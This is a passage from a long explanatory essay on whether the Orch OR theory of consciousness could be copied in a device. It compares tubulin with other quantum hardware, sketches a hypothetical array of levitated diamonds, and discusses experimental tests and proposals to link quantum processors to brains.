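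Controlling individual dimers would be even harder. Each platinum wire on the chip is 4 micrometres wide, so it touches a length of tube containing about 6,000 dimers. Even the 200 nm gap in Bandyopadhyay's conductivity measurements spans about 300. His group has imaged single proteins in a microtubule with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a very fine tip over a surface. But setting a dimer's quantum state is much harder than imaging it, and a computer would have to control thousands of dimers within a microsecond.

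A device that copies the Orch OR mechanism might not need such precise control, because a neuron presumably doesn't set each dimer separately either. But a solution of purified tubulin lacks the proteins and signals that are supposed to do the orchestrating. Biochemists can add MAPs, CaMKII and calcium, but the theory doesn't cover how much to add or where the proteins should attach. The microtubules themselves may also differ from a neuron's, since those in axons have a different dimer spacing from unstabilised ones assembled in a dish.

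### A dish of living neurons

Using whole neurons could avoid many of these problems, because they assemble their own microtubules, attach the right proteins and replace them when they wear out. In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs reported growing about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on an electrode chip and connecting them to a simplified version of the video game *Pong*. Electrical pulses represented the ball's position, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. Rallies became longer as the game went on.

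By Hameroff and Penrose's figures, about 20,000 neurons have enough tubulin for one conscious moment, so this culture would have 40 times as many neurons as it needed. That doesn't mean it was conscious, even if Orch OR is right, because the theory also requires a shared, orchestrated quantum state. Nobody has shown that such a state exists in a dish or a brain.

If brains use the mechanism, cultured neurons might use it too. But the cells would have built it themselves, as they do in a growing brain. The result would be more brain tissue with wires attached, and making it wouldn't teach researchers how to build the mechanism. The dish would also contain synapses, ion channels and receptors, so any experience in it would fit theories that give microtubules no special role. To learn whether the microtubules mattered, researchers would have to change them without disturbing transport or anything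 else in the cell that depends on them.

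## Building the device from other materials

A microtubule has to stay wet and warm, and nobody can set the states of its dimers one at a time. Another material might be dry, cold and easy to control. Orch OR allows substitutes that meet its six conditions, but a builder first has to know which of tubulin's properties the substitute must share.

### What is special about tubulin

Proponents usually start with the aromatic rings in which Orch OR places its quantum states. In *Orch OR*, Hameroff counts 86 of them in each tubulin dimer. Neighbouring tryptophans, which contain such rings, are 1 to 2 nm apart, close enough to pass energy to each other. But nearly all proteins contain aromatic rings, and other materials pack them far more tightly. In graphite, the sheets of rings are a third of a nanometre apart.

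Tubulin also holds its rings in a regular lattice. In one model that Gassab and colleagues describe, each turn of the microtubule has 104 tryptophans, and the calculated superradiance disappears if their directions are random or even partly random. A disordered collection of rings therefore wouldn't reproduce it. However, other molecules also form orderly tubes, and Penrose's collapse rule doesn't depend on superradiance.

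Tubulin is a poor choice for gravitational collapse because its nuclei are light, and a nucleus's contribution to E_G grows as the square of its mass. With the same spread, a gold nucleus contributes 270 times as much as a carbon nucleus, and a gram of gold contributes 16 times as much as a gram of carbon.

Tubulin's advantage is that it is already inside neurons, where other proteins connect it to the membrane and the cell replaces it when it wears out. Echternach cites an experiment by Larson and colleagues on *Euplotes*, a single-celled creature that coordinates its gait with fibres made of microtubules. A drug that stabilises microtubules improved the coordination, and one that breaks them down abolished it. The fibres may simply be mechanical linkages, but the experiment shows that microtubules can help to control behaviour. A device could get its inputs and outputs without tubulin.

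### What proponents say about substitutes

Hameroff was interested in other hardware before Orch OR. In his 1987 book, he suggested downloading consciousness into arrays of microtubules, which would keep the protein but not the neuron. The University of Arizona's *Biographical Sketch* (2016) also lists a 1993 book he produced with Djuro Koruga and three others, *C60 Fullerene: From Nanobiology to Nanotechnology*. C60, a hollow ball of 60 carbon atoms, is the best-known fullerene. The book came out before the first Orch OR papers, so it wasn't a proposal to build that mechanism from carbon.

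In 1998 Hameroff wrote that engineers might copy two features of microtubules, the cylindrical lattice and the alternation between isolation and contact. He expected objective reduction to be much harder to copy, because it would take nanograms of matter in superposition. He called the task formidable but possible, and thought a quantum computer with objective reduction might be the only route to a conscious computer. In *Conduction pathways in microtubules, biological quantum computation, and consciousness* (2002), Hameroff, Nip and colleagues suggested that the shapes of proteins in general might behave like qubits, which would make tubulin one candidate among many.

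He has since become more particular about chemistry. In April 2025 he told Hunt, in *Stuart Hameroff on Pleasure, Evolution, Microtubules and Consciousness*, that he doubts silicon can ever be conscious, because consciousness needs quantum effects that he associates with aromatic rings. He said the designers of chips that imitate the brain's circuits or electromagnetic fields were working in the right direction but still had far to go. He said "maybe" about quantum computers made from aromatic molecules.

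Silicon can hold quantum states very well. In 2013 Saeedi and colleagues kept the nuclear spins of phosphorus atoms in a silicon crystal coherent for 39 minutes at room temperature, although they had to cool the crystal to set and read the spins. Ordinary computer chips don't use superposition because of their design rather than the silicon in them.

Hameroff's recent work also makes a living cell seem less necessary. He is working with the planetary scientist Dante Lauretta to look for quantum oscillations in organic molecules from the asteroid Bennu, and wants to know whether anaesthetics affect these oscillations. He suspects that primitive feelings came before life. If he is right, the simplest experiences don't require tubulin or neurons.

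In his 1998 paper, Hameroff compared microtubules with other quantum hardware by dividing each system's coherence time by the time it needs for one operation. The ratio was 10¹³ for trapped ions and 10⁸ for microtubules. But he had no measured coherence time for microtubules, so he used 100 milliseconds, the period of a brain rhythm. With the 10⁻⁴ seconds that he and his colleagues later calculated, the microtubule ratio falls to 10⁵. Tegmark's estimate of 10⁻¹³ seconds is too short for a dimer to complete even one operation.

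That score also leaves out mass, which Orch OR depends on. A better comparison would include how long a material stays coherent and at what temperature, how much mass it displaces, how well people can control it, and how many elements they can get to work together.

### Hardware built to hold quantum states

Superconducting qubits are easy to control with microwave pulses, but they operate within a few hundredths of a degree of absolute zero. In 2025 Bland and colleagues at Princeton University reported qubits made of tantalum on silicon that kept their energy for up to 1.68 milliseconds. The same year, Javadi-Abhari and colleagues at IBM put 120 superconducting qubits into a superposition of "all 0" and "all 1". The state had a fidelity of 56 per cent to the ideal one, and any fidelity above 50 per cent shows that the whole group is entangled.

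Orch OR needs joint superpositions like this one, but these circuits displace so little mass that collapse would take about a month, even under favourable assumptions.

Trapped ions and atoms keep their coherence much longer. In 2021 Wang and colleagues estimated from their measurements that a single ytterbium ion could stay coherent for more than an hour. They held it in a vacuum, where a second, laser-cooled ion kept it cold. In 2025 Manetsch and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology held 6,100 caesium atoms in a grid of laser beams, with a coherence time of 12.6 seconds. The same year, the company Quantinuum announced its largest ion computer, which has 98 qubits.

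The two states of such a qubit differ in how the spins of the electron and the nucleus line up, so the atom is in the same place in both. Physicists can also put an ion in a superposition of two places. For an ytterbium ion whose position is uncertain by about 5 nm, the superposition would take about 3 billion years to collapse. Collapse in 25 milliseconds would require about 4 × 10¹⁸ ions to share one superposition.

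Diamond can keep spins coherent at room temperature. In some diamonds a nitrogen atom sits next to a gap where a carbon atom is missing, and electrons at this defect have a spin that researchers can set and read with light and microwaves. Herbschleb and colleagues measured a coherence time of 2.4 milliseconds for this spin in 2019. In 2012 Maurer and colleagues kept the spin of a nearby carbon nucleus coherent for more than a second, also at room temperature. Connecting many spins is more difficult. Bradley and colleagues controlled ten spins at a single defect in 2019, but in a diamond cooled to about 4 kelvin.

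But diamond has the same weakness as the spin version of Orch OR, because flipping a spin displaces almost no mass.

### Carbon cages, dyes and proteins

C60 itself can be in two places at once. In 1999 Arndt and colleagues in Vienna sent C60 molecules from an oven at about 900 kelvin through a grating and saw interference. The molecules' heat didn't destroy the interference because they flew through a vacuum and emitted too little light to reveal their paths. Under Penrose's rule, such a superposition should last more than ten million years. A collapse in 25 milliseconds would require about 10¹⁶ molecules, or 20 micrograms of C60, in one joint superposition.

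The C60 cage can also protect the spin of an atom inside it. Morton and colleagues reported in 2006 that a nitrogen atom inside C60 kept its spin coherence for a quarter of a millisecond at 170 kelvin. Carbon nanotubes look more like microtubules, but their coherence times are shorter. Neukelmance and colleagues (2025) measured a coherence time of about 1.3 microseconds for an electronic qubit in a nanotube close to absolute zero.

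Echternach points to another nanotube experiment, in which Reiter and colleagues reported coherent motion of protons in water at up to 300 kelvin. The nanotubes were 1.4 to 1.6 nm wide, about a tenth as wide as a microtubule's core. The team measured the distribution of the protons' momentum, which doesn't show how long a superposition lasts.

#### Aromatic networks

Excitons travel farther in some dyes than in tubulin, so dyes would already be the better material if distance were the important property. Some cyanine dyes self-assemble in water into double-walled tubes about 13 nm wide. Caram and colleagues fixed such tubes in a sugar glass and estimated in 2016 that excitons travelled 1.6 ± 1 micrometres at room temperature, about 240 times the distance Kalra and colleagues found in microtubules. But in these tubes, as in microtubules, an exciton can travel a long way without keeping its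 phase.

Echternach's best example of an aromatic network at room temperature is a set of belts that Rodríguez-Rubio and colleagues built from porphyrins, ring-shaped molecules related to the pigment in blood. In a magnetic field, 80 to 120 electrons circulate around the whole loop of each belt, as electrons do on a smaller scale in benzene. The electrons are spread out in the molecule's normal, stable state, so the current doesn't show that anyone could put the belt into a superposition of two chosen states.

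Hameroff and Penrose cite a 2003 experiment in which Ouyang and Awschalom passed electron spins through benzene-like rings, and the transfer worked better as the temperature rose. A 2024 experiment by Yamauchi and colleagues comes closer to what Hameroff is looking for. They used light to create pairs of linked excitations in an ordered framework of aromatic molecules, and the spins of these pairs stayed coherent for more than 100 nanoseconds at room temperature. This is about a million times longer than electronic coherence usually lasts in warm proteins, but again it is spin coherence, which displaces almost no mass.

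#### A protein that works as a qubit

In 2025 Feder and colleagues at the University of Chicago turned enhanced yellow fluorescent protein, a standard dye for labelling cells, into a qubit. The protein forms a barrel around a light-absorbing group with an aromatic ring. Laser light excites this group into a state with spin, microwaves control the spin, and an infrared pulse makes the protein emit light that is used to read the spin's state. With repeated corrective pulses, the spin stayed coherent for 16 microseconds at liquid-nitrogen temperature.

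The team also made mammalian cells produce the protein, and controlled its spin inside them. At room temperature, the team could still detect the spin's response to microwaves, though less clearly. A protein can therefore hold a qubit that people can control and read, which nobody has shown for tubulin. The experiment supports Hameroff's view that aromatic groups inside proteins are good places to look for quantum effects. But the qubit is a single spin in a laser-excited molecule, and it isn't entangled with its neighbours. Protein engineers could try to attach such qubits to a regular lattice, perhaps even to a microtubule, but the spins would still displace too little mass.

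#### Bandyopadhyay's organic devices

Hameroff is most hopeful about the work of Bandyopadhyay, who calls his planned artificial brain a "nanobrain". In 2008 Bandyopadhyay and Somobrata Acharya arranged 16 small ring-shaped molecules around a seventeenth. Each molecule had four states, so the outer 16 had 4¹⁶, or about 4 billion, possible combinations. Changing the central molecule with the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope changed the other 16 at the same time.

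Two years later, Bandyopadhyay and his colleagues reported a layer of similar molecules that worked as a cellular automaton and imitated the spread of heat and the growth of a tumour. Hameroff describes the newer designs as organic molecules that arrange themselves into helical oscillators, begin to oscillate together and compute, while other equipment communicates with them by light.

The 2008 and 2010 devices switch between definite states, so they are closer to Hameroff's microtubule automata than to Orch OR. Orch OR would require the molecules to share a superposition, and neither experiment tested for that.

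### Levitated particles

Physicists who want to put heavier objects in superposition can use laser light to hold a glass bead in a vacuum, so that it touches nothing. In 2020 Delić and colleagues used a bead 143 nm wide, containing about a hundred million atoms, and cooled its motion to the lowest quantum state while the equipment around it stayed at room temperature.

Even in that state, a bead's position is slightly uncertain. In 2025 Rossi and colleagues in Zurich briefly weakened the trap around a 100 nm bead and spread its wave over about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, more than three times the starting value. A superposition of two positions that far apart would take roughly seven years to collapse, but the trapping laser disturbs such a bead within microseconds.

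The bead weighs several thousand times as much as a Vienna sodium cluster, but its wave covers only a small fraction of the bead's width. No system in this comparison combines a large mass, a wide separation and a long coherence time.

### Why coherence and mass conflict

When a molecule absorbs light, its electrons rearrange and its nuclei shift to new positions. If nuclei with a total mass M vibrate at angular frequency ω and shift by a distance d, the shift releases an energy

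λ = ½Mω²d².

Nuclei in a warm material are already moving at random. The more strongly they respond to the electrons, the faster this motion scrambles the electrons' phase. A common estimate of how long the coherence lasts is

τ ≈ ħ/√(λkT).

For the bacterial photosynthesis protein, modellers often set λ at about 7 × 10⁻²² joules, which gives a coherence time of 60 femtoseconds at room temperature, close to what Duan and colleagues measured. Doubling d would halve the coherence time. It would also quadruple E_G, as long as d stayed below the nuclei's own spread, but that increase is tiny compared with what collapse requires. Chemists who want long coherence therefore choose molecules whose nuclei hardly move, and engineers who use spins reduce that motion even further.

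An isolated object in two places has a different problem, because the large size and wide separation that gravitational collapse requires also speed up decoherence.

Adding more elements doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose that one element on its own would collapse after a time t_c, and that random collisions would destroy its coherence after a time t_d. If N such elements share a joint superposition, they displace N times as much mass, so collapse takes t_c/N. But a collision with any one of them spoils the whole superposition, so coherence lasts t_d/N. N cancels out. Collapse comes first only if t_c is shorter than t_d for a single element. (Tegmark's formula has √N in place of N because his ions exert a steady push and don't collide at random.)

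t_c is about 6 trillion times t_d for the sodium clusters and about 3 trillion times t_d for the diamond vibrations that put 10¹⁶ atoms into superposition. For superconducting qubits, t_c is more than a billion times t_d, even on the favourable assumptions that give them a collapse time of one month.

### A device that would reach the threshold

In 2017 Bose and colleagues proposed an experiment to test whether gravity can entangle two diamonds, each with a mass of about 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms and one controllable spin. A magnetic field that varies from place to place pushes the two spin states in opposite directions, so a diamond whose spin is in superposition ends up in two places up to 250 micrometres apart. Under Penrose's rule, each diamond's superposition would collapse after about 12 milliseconds, so a single diamond displaces enough mass for Orch OR.

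One diamond in two places holds only one qubit, though, which leaves very little to orchestrate. A hypothetical Orch OR device could instead spread the mass over many smaller diamonds.

1. *Mass.* Each diamond is a ball 100 nm wide with a mass of about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, in a superposition of two places 200 nm apart. Its E_G is about 4 × 10⁻³⁹ joules, so on its own it would collapse after about seven hours. A million of them in one joint superposition would collapse in 25 milliseconds. Together they weigh about 2 nanograms, which agrees with Hameroff's estimate from 1998.
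2. *Information.* The two alternatives are two patterns of positions across the million diamonds. If the patterns are random, they differ at only half the diamonds, so the device needs 2 million.
3. *Control.* Microwaves set and entangle the spins, and a magnetic field then separates the positions. If the field changes by 10,000 tesla per metre and no other force interferes, this takes about 1.4 milliseconds.
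4. *Isolation.* At 4 kelvin, the pressure has to be below about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ atmospheres to keep the expected number of gas collisions under one in 25 milliseconds, counting all million diamonds. Researchers at CERN have inferred even lower pressures in sealed traps for antiprotons. Laser light would disturb the diamonds, so magnetic or electric fields would have to hold them.
5. *Output.* After the collapse, detectors read the pattern, and a computer uses it to control a robot or to prepare the next cycle.

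The design avoids the dispute over how far nuclei are smeared out because each diamond moves further than its own width. A version for the faster form of Orch OR, in which collapse takes a ten-millionth of a second, would need 250 billion diamonds, and the magnetic field would separate them far too slowly.

The joint superposition is the least feasible part. The Vienna clusters have less than a six-thousandth of the mass of one of these diamonds, and the IBM team entangled 120 qubits, while this device would need a million entangled diamonds. For the joint state to last 25 milliseconds, each diamond would need enough protection to stay coherent for seven hours by itself. The spins in diamonds this small also usually lose coherence in less than a millisecond.

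Fewer, larger diamonds would be easier to isolate. For a ball of radius r, the rate of collapse grows as r⁵ and the rate of gas collisions only as r². A single ball 1.5 micrometres wide could meet the mass requirement at a pressure several thousand times higher than the million small ones need. But it would hold only one qubit, so the builder has to choose between easier isolation and storing more information.

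### Copying orchestration without a circuit diagram

An engineer can replace an old radio valve with a transistor because the circuit diagram shows what output the part must give for each input, but Orch OR has no equivalent diagram. Hameroff and Penrose require the superposition to be "adequately organized, imbued with cognitive information, and capable of integration and computation". A large quantum computer already holds organised information and computes with it, but Hameroff and Penrose don't say what would make that information "cognitive".

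In 1998 Hameroff gave the example of a half-recognised face. The superposition contains three possible answers, Amy, Betty and Carol, and it collapses to Carol, the right one. Two qubits could represent the names as 00, 01 and 10. If all three have equal weight, an ordinary collapse gives Carol one time in three. A quantum program could first raise that chance by making the wrong answers cancel, but then the program has done the recognising, and a random collapse is enough to produce the answer.

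Hameroff compares the non-computable influence on the outcome to the wind acting on a sailboat. A robot sailor can set the sails by following a program, but where the boat lands also depends on the wind. An engineer could build the part that follows a program, but to copy the whole mechanism, they would have to know which settings of that part let the non-computable influence act, and the theory doesn't specify them.

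The proposed role of MAPs is a little more concrete. In the 1998 account, a MAP breaks the microtubule's isolation where it attaches and prevents coherence there. The attachment points act as nodes, much as a finger on a guitar string fixes a point and changes the note. A builder could imitate this by disturbing chosen elements of the device. But there are about 2 × 10²⁵ ways to choose 10 attachment sites among the 1,560 dimers in a micrometre of microtubule, and the theory has no rule for telling which of them would produce the proposed orchestration.

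A builder using tubulin could leave many of these questions open and copy as much of the neuron as possible. With diamonds, the builder has to decide whether each element should interact with six neighbours, whether the winding paths around the tube matter, and whether to copy the different genetic varieties of tubulin. If the device then did nothing unusual, a defender of Orch OR could say that the builder had left out a feature that matters.

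The table therefore has no column for orchestration. "Too little" means that, at the scale people have reached, there is too little mass for a collapse in 25 milliseconds.

| Material | Coherence time and temperature | Displaced mass | Control | Scale so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubulin | Not measured | Too little, if the nuclei are as spread out as in ordinary solids | No control of single dimers | Easy to grow in bulk, but no shared quantum state shown |
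| Superconducting circuits | About a millisecond, near absolute zero | Too little | Very good | 120 qubits in one joint state |
| Trapped ions and atoms | Seconds to an hour, in a vacuum with laser cooling | Almost none in normal use | Very good | 98 ions in a computer, 6,100 atoms in a grid |
| Spins in diamond | 2.4 milliseconds for electrons and over a second for nuclei, at room temperature | Almost none | Good | About ten connected spins |
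| C60 with nitrogen inside | 0.25 milliseconds at 170 kelvin | Almost none | Moderate | Many separate molecules |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.3 microseconds, near absolute zero | Almost none | Good | Single qubits |
| Aromatic framework | Over 100 nanoseconds at room temperature | Almost none | Limited | Many separate pairs of excitations |
| Yellow fluorescent protein | 16 microseconds at liquid-nitrogen temperature | Almost none | Good | Many separate proteins |
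| Levitated glass beads | Microseconds in a laser trap | Too little, because they barely move | Good for one bead | One or a few beads |
| Bandyopadhyay's organic devices | Not measured | Not measured | By microscope tip | 17 molecules, then a larger layer |
| Hypothetical diamond array | Needs 25 milliseconds as a group, at about 4 kelvin | Enough | Partly demonstrated, on single spins | Not built; needs 1 to 2 million diamonds |

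## How to test a finished device

Four physical tests could show whether the array of a million small diamonds, or a tubulin device meant to do the same job, carries out the process in Orch OR. The first test is for coherence, because the device must hold a lasting superposition before gravity can collapse it or an anaesthetic can disrupt it.

| Test | What a pass would show | What a failure would show |
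|---|---|---|
| Does coherence last as long as designed? | The device is isolated well enough for Penrose's rule to matter | The surroundings end the superposition first, so the device doesn't copy the mechanism |
| Does the superposition end after about ħ/E_G? | Gravity, or something that depends on mass in the same way, causes collapse | Penrose's rule is wrong, if the superposition lasts much longer |
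| Do the outcomes depart from quantum probabilities? | Standard quantum mechanics is incomplete | Penrose's non-computable influence is absent, or too subtle to detect |
| Do anaesthetics disrupt the device in line with their potency? | The device shares a property that microtubules are said to have | The copy lacks that property, or microtubules never had it |

### Whether coherence lasts

Checking one qubit for coherence is easy. An experimenter starts the qubit in state 0, puts it into an equal superposition, waits, and applies the same operation again. If coherence has survived, the qubit returns to 0. In general, the chance of measuring 0 is ½(1 + C), where C falls from 1 to 0 as coherence disappears. Repeating the test with longer and longer waits gives the coherence time.

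A joint superposition of a million diamonds is much harder to check. Anyone who ignores even one diamond sees no interference in the rest, because its position records which pattern the others are in. The experimenters could read all the diamonds and combine the results, but if each reading is wrong once in 10,000 times, the signal shrinks by a factor of about 10⁸⁷. A better method would be to reverse the steps that entangled the diamonds until the coherence of the whole array is in a single spin, and then read that spin. This takes about a million operations, so each can fail at most about once in a million times.

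Nobody can reverse the steps in tubulin, but *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* (Neven, Zalcman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that doesn't require control of individual dimers. Two well-understood qubits would each interact with a biological sample but not with each other. The sample could be a microtubule, a nerve cell or a brain organoid (a pinhead-sized ball of brain tissue grown from stem cells). If the qubits became entangled, the sample couldn't be purely classical, by the same argument that Kerskens and López Pérez applied to their brain scans. Entanglement wouldn't show that the sample stays coherent for 25 milliseconds or that billions of dimers take part. A lack of entanglement would show even less, because the qubits might have interacted too weakly with the sample, or with the wrong part of it.

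### Whether gravity ends the superposition

As with a condensate, the experimenters can separate gravitational collapse from ordinary decoherence by varying the conditions. If gas and gravity are the only causes, the array loses coherence at a rate of

Γ = cP + E_G/ħ,

where P is the gas pressure and c is a constant. Suppose the array loses coherence 80 times a second at one pressure, 60 times at half that pressure and 50 times at a quarter. The line through these points reaches 40 times a second at zero pressure, which is the rate that a collapse time of 25 milliseconds predicts.

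The diamonds also give off heat radiation, which carries away information about their position and doesn't depend on the pressure. The table shows roughly how each cause should respond to three changes.

| Change | Rate of gravitational collapse | Rate of loss from gas | Rate of loss from heat radiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the pressure | Same | 2 times | Same |
| Double the distance between the two positions | 1.13 times | Same | 4 times |
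| Double both the distance and the diamonds' width | 32 times | 4 times | 32 times |

Changing only the distance distinguishes gravity from heat radiation, whereas both can produce the factor of 32 when the width of the diamonds changes.

If Penrose's rule gives an average lifetime of 25 milliseconds and collapse is random, the chance that a superposition lasts a full second is e⁻⁴⁰, or about 4 in a billion billion. An array that regularly stayed in superposition that long would refute the rule. If the array lost its coherence after a microsecond, the rule would remain untested.

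### Whether the outcomes are non-computable

In standard quantum mechanics, the superposition fixes the probability of each outcome. A device with two equally likely outcomes and 40 collapses a second would complete a million runs in about seven hours. Each outcome should occur about 500,000 times, with a typical deviation of 500. If one occurred 505,000 times, faulty equipment would be a much better explanation than chance.

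A real departure from quantum mechanics would also conflict with relativity. Suppose two laboratories share entangled pairs of qubits that always give matching results, and the device in one of them can make its qubits give 0 in 60 per cent of cases. The other laboratory would then also get 0 in 60 per cent of cases, however far away it was. By switching the influence on and off for a thousand pairs at a time, the first laboratory could send a message faster than light. Penrose's influence would have to avoid this, perhaps by leaving the overall frequencies unchanged and affecting only which run gives which outcome.

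Statisticians could look for patterns in the order of the outcomes, but they could never prove that the order was non-computable, because every finite list has a program that produces it. If the device gives 1, 0, 0, 1, "print 1001" is such a program. A program for a million outcomes may have to contain the whole list, but it still exists. Only an endless sequence, or a rule that covers infinitely many cases, can be non-computable, and an experiment always produces finitely many outcomes.

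Even an endless record wouldn't be enough to support Penrose, because an endless series of fair coin tosses is almost certainly non-computable too. All programs can be numbered, and each produces at most one endless sequence, so the chance that the tosses match any of them is zero. Penrose needs outcomes that are non-computable and also help the system understand something.

One could test whether the device does something no computer can by asking it which of a million programs will eventually stop. But an ordinary computer could answer correctly for every program if it were given the number that stop. It would run them all side by side until that many had stopped, and the rest would never stop. The number is at most a million, so it fits into 20 bits. A perfect score would be astonishing, but it wouldn't prove that the device did anything a computer can't.

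The examiners would also have trouble marking the answers. They can confirm that a program stops by running it for long enough. To confirm that a program never stops, they need a proof, and a computer that searches through all possible proofs would eventually find the same one. A long run of correct answers to questions that mathematicians settled only later would still be good evidence of an unusual ability. Showing that the ability is non-computable would require a well-tested theory of collapse, and Penrose also expects such a theory to settle the matter.

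### Whether anaesthetics disrupt it

Ma and Wang propose a preregistered experiment to measure energy transfer or vibrations in microtubule networks exposed to several anaesthetics at several concentrations. The signal should weaken as the dose rises, and the more potent anaesthetics should weaken it at lower doses. A tubulin device could go through the same test, with the non-anaesthetic gases F6 and TFMB as controls.

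The anaesthetic test makes no sense for the diamond array. Diamonds have no oily pockets for a gas to settle in, and the array needs an almost perfect vacuum. Any gas would end the array's superposition, even helium, which isn't an anaesthetic at ordinary pressure.

Xenon would be a more demanding test for a tubulin device. The 2018 mouse study tested four xenon isotopes on 20 mice each. The two isotopes with nuclear spin were about 30 per cent less potent as anaesthetics than the two without. If xenon works by disturbing a quantum state in microtubules, and spin explains the difference in potency, the isotopes without spin should disturb the device more.

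The mouse result needs repeating first, and Neven and colleagues plan to do that in organoids and fruit flies. New Scientist (2024) reported that the group wants to compare how strongly each xenon isotope suppresses electrical signals in the organoids, which are 2 to 3 millimetres across and have about 100,000 neurons each. Xenon doesn't fully anaesthetise flies at normal pressure, so the researchers will measure the pressure at which each isotope stops the flies moving. In March 2026, the review *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* described the results as still forthcoming.

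In the journal's open peer review of *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, the team said that a robust isotope effect would probably be impossible to explain classically. But an effect that depends on nuclear spin could come from small-scale chemistry. For example, the isotopes might pass through living tissue at different rates, so less of one reaches its target. Since nobody knows whether an organoid is conscious, the organoid experiment can show only how xenon affects its electrical activity.

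### Whether the device is conscious

A device that passed all four tests would be running the physical process in Orch OR, as far as anyone could measure. Its behaviour wouldn't tell us whether it was conscious. Suppose the device controls a robot. Engineers could record how often it chooses each action in each situation, then replace it with an ordinary computer that picks actions at random with the same probabilities. The robot would behave as before. According to Hameroff and Penrose, the robot might be conscious with the original device but would not be with the computer, while a functionalist would see no reason to treat the two cases differently.

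Asking a device whether it is conscious wouldn't help if it had learned to talk from human writing. Heffernan's *Our Consciousness Is Linked to Our Humanity, and AI Should Extend It* describes a test of GPT-3, an early language model, in which changing one word of the question led it to deny being sentient in some runs and claim to be sentient in others.

Instead of testing behaviour, researchers can look inside the machine for features that are important in theories of consciousness. The best-known attempt is a 2023 report by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 colleagues, who listed these features as indicators and concluded that no AI system of the time seemed to be conscious. They assumed computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness, so they set aside theories like Orch OR. A simulation of the diamond array could have all the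 same indicators as the array itself, so they would not show whether the array had something the simulation lacked.

A 2025 article by many of the same researchers describes the method more broadly as working out what any existing or future neuroscientific theory implies for a given system. For Orch OR, the list would contain physical measurements such as the coherence time and the displaced mass, but it would also need an entry for orchestration, which nobody knows how to measure.

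An indicator of consciousness is only as reliable as the theory behind it. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, say a test for consciousness would be a key development, but they cite a review that counted more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. Another review they cite found that only 15 per cent of experiments on these theories challenged a theory.

A test that finds gravitational collapse should raise your confidence in Orch OR, because Orch OR requires it. Suppose, for illustration, that before the test you give gravitational collapse a 10 per cent chance of being real and Orch OR a 2 per cent chance of being true. If the test finds collapse, your confidence in Orch OR should rise to 0.02/0.10, or 20 per cent. The remaining 80 per cent is the chance that gravity collapses superpositions and has nothing to do with minds. Measuring the collapse time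 more precisely wouldn't reduce that chance.

### Linking the device to a brain

Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, and his colleagues want to connect a machine to a person who can report what the connection feels like, instead of judging the machine from the outside. One of his co-authors is Christof Koch, a neuroscientist known for his search for the brain activity that accompanies consciousness.

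Unlike Orch OR, their theory leaves out gravity and places the conscious moment when a superposition forms, not when it collapses. They adopt Hugh Everett's "many worlds" interpretation, in which superpositions never truly collapse and every outcome occurs in some branch of reality. On their account, three qubits that go from 000 to a definite 111 experience nothing, but if they go to a superposition of 100, 010 and 001, there is an experience of one of those three patterns. Qubits that aren't entangled with one another have separate experiences. If this is right, existing quantum computers already have very simple experiences.

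They moved the conscious moment because of a problem they see in Penrose's version. Their example is three distant qubits in the entangled state 000 + 111, one of which is measured. If only the first qubit to be measured has an experience, there may be no fact about which one it is, because observers moving at different speeds can disagree about the order of distant measurements. If all three have an experience, they argue, someone could send Morse code to the other two faster than light. A referee objected that entanglement can't carry messages. The team replied that this is true in textbook quantum mechanics, but that Penrose's proposal goes beyond it. Even so, nobody could receive a message this way unless the experience changed what a distant qubit does.

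In the proposed experiment, a quantum processor would become entangled with whatever quantum states in the brain underlie experience. If the brain and the processor contributed ten qubits each, either could be in a superposition of 1,024 bit patterns, and together they could be in a superposition of about a million. The researchers predict that the person would report a richer experience with the link than without it. They could also measure the processor's qubits, ask how the person felt, and look for bit patterns that go with pleasant or unpleasant feelings. They think the same set-up could test Penrose's original idea, since a collapse into a state that takes more bits to describe should also feel richer.

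This test can work only if the brain contains qubits that matter to experience and the equipment can reach them without destroying their coherence. The extra experience must also influence memory and speech, or the person couldn't report it.

The referee complained that the team had not said which qubits in the brain it planned to connect to, or how. The team added a list of candidates, including microtubules and nuclear spins, but declined to choose before the simpler experiments were done. The referee also pointed out that the same state can count as a superposition or as a definite state, depending on which set of states one treats as basic. If experience arises when a superposition forms, one set must be the right one. The team answered that interaction with the surroundings may select that set, as several physicists have proposed. In the second round of review, the referee remained sceptical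 but accepted the paper as a discussion piece.

Another difficulty is that, under standard quantum mechanics, a person's reports can't depend on whether their brain stays entangled with a processor if the two have no further contact. Suppose a brain qubit and a processor qubit are in the state 00 + 11. Measuring the brain qubit gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, whether the processor qubit stays entangled or someone measures it first. If the brain and processor do stay in contact, the person may feel something new simply because the link is stimulating neurons, as ordinary electrodes can.

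The experimenters would therefore need to compare the working link with an identical one whose coherence they deliberately disrupt. If people who didn't know which link was on consistently reported richer experiences with the coherent one, that would show that coherence makes a difference to the brain, but not that the processor has experiences when it is disconnected.

The team also suggests that an excess of pleasant over unpleasant states could be a sign of free choice. But pleasant states might just be more probable. Only an excess over the calculated quantum probabilities would suggest a choice, and such an excess would contradict the textbook quantum mechanics the rest of the proposal relies on.

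No one has tried to make such a link. *Quantum mechanics and the puzzle of human consciousness*, published by the Allen Institute, where Koch works, describes it as currently impossible. Koch thinks it is unlikely in his lifetime and remains sceptical that quantum effects survive in a warm, wet brain. Neven and colleagues hope that sensors based on defects in diamond, combined with light-controlled neurons, may eventually make the link possible. For now they are working on xenon, with funding from the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation. Two of the nine authors work for Google, and Koch has a financial interest in a company that is developing a device to detect consciousness in patients.

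### A company with a quantum robot

Nirvanic, a company in Vancouver, says it is already testing whether quantum computing can make robots conscious. Its founder, the physicist Suzanne Gildert, used a quantum computer to control a robot's motion while working at the quantum computer maker D-Wave, according to The Quantum Insider's *Vancouver-based Quantum-AI Startup Nirvanic Consciousness Technologies Emerges From Stealth*. She later co-founded two robotics companies. The University of Arizona's *Plenary Abstracts June 6* (2025) describes Nirvanic's mission as understanding consciousness in order to build it in machines and enhance it in people.

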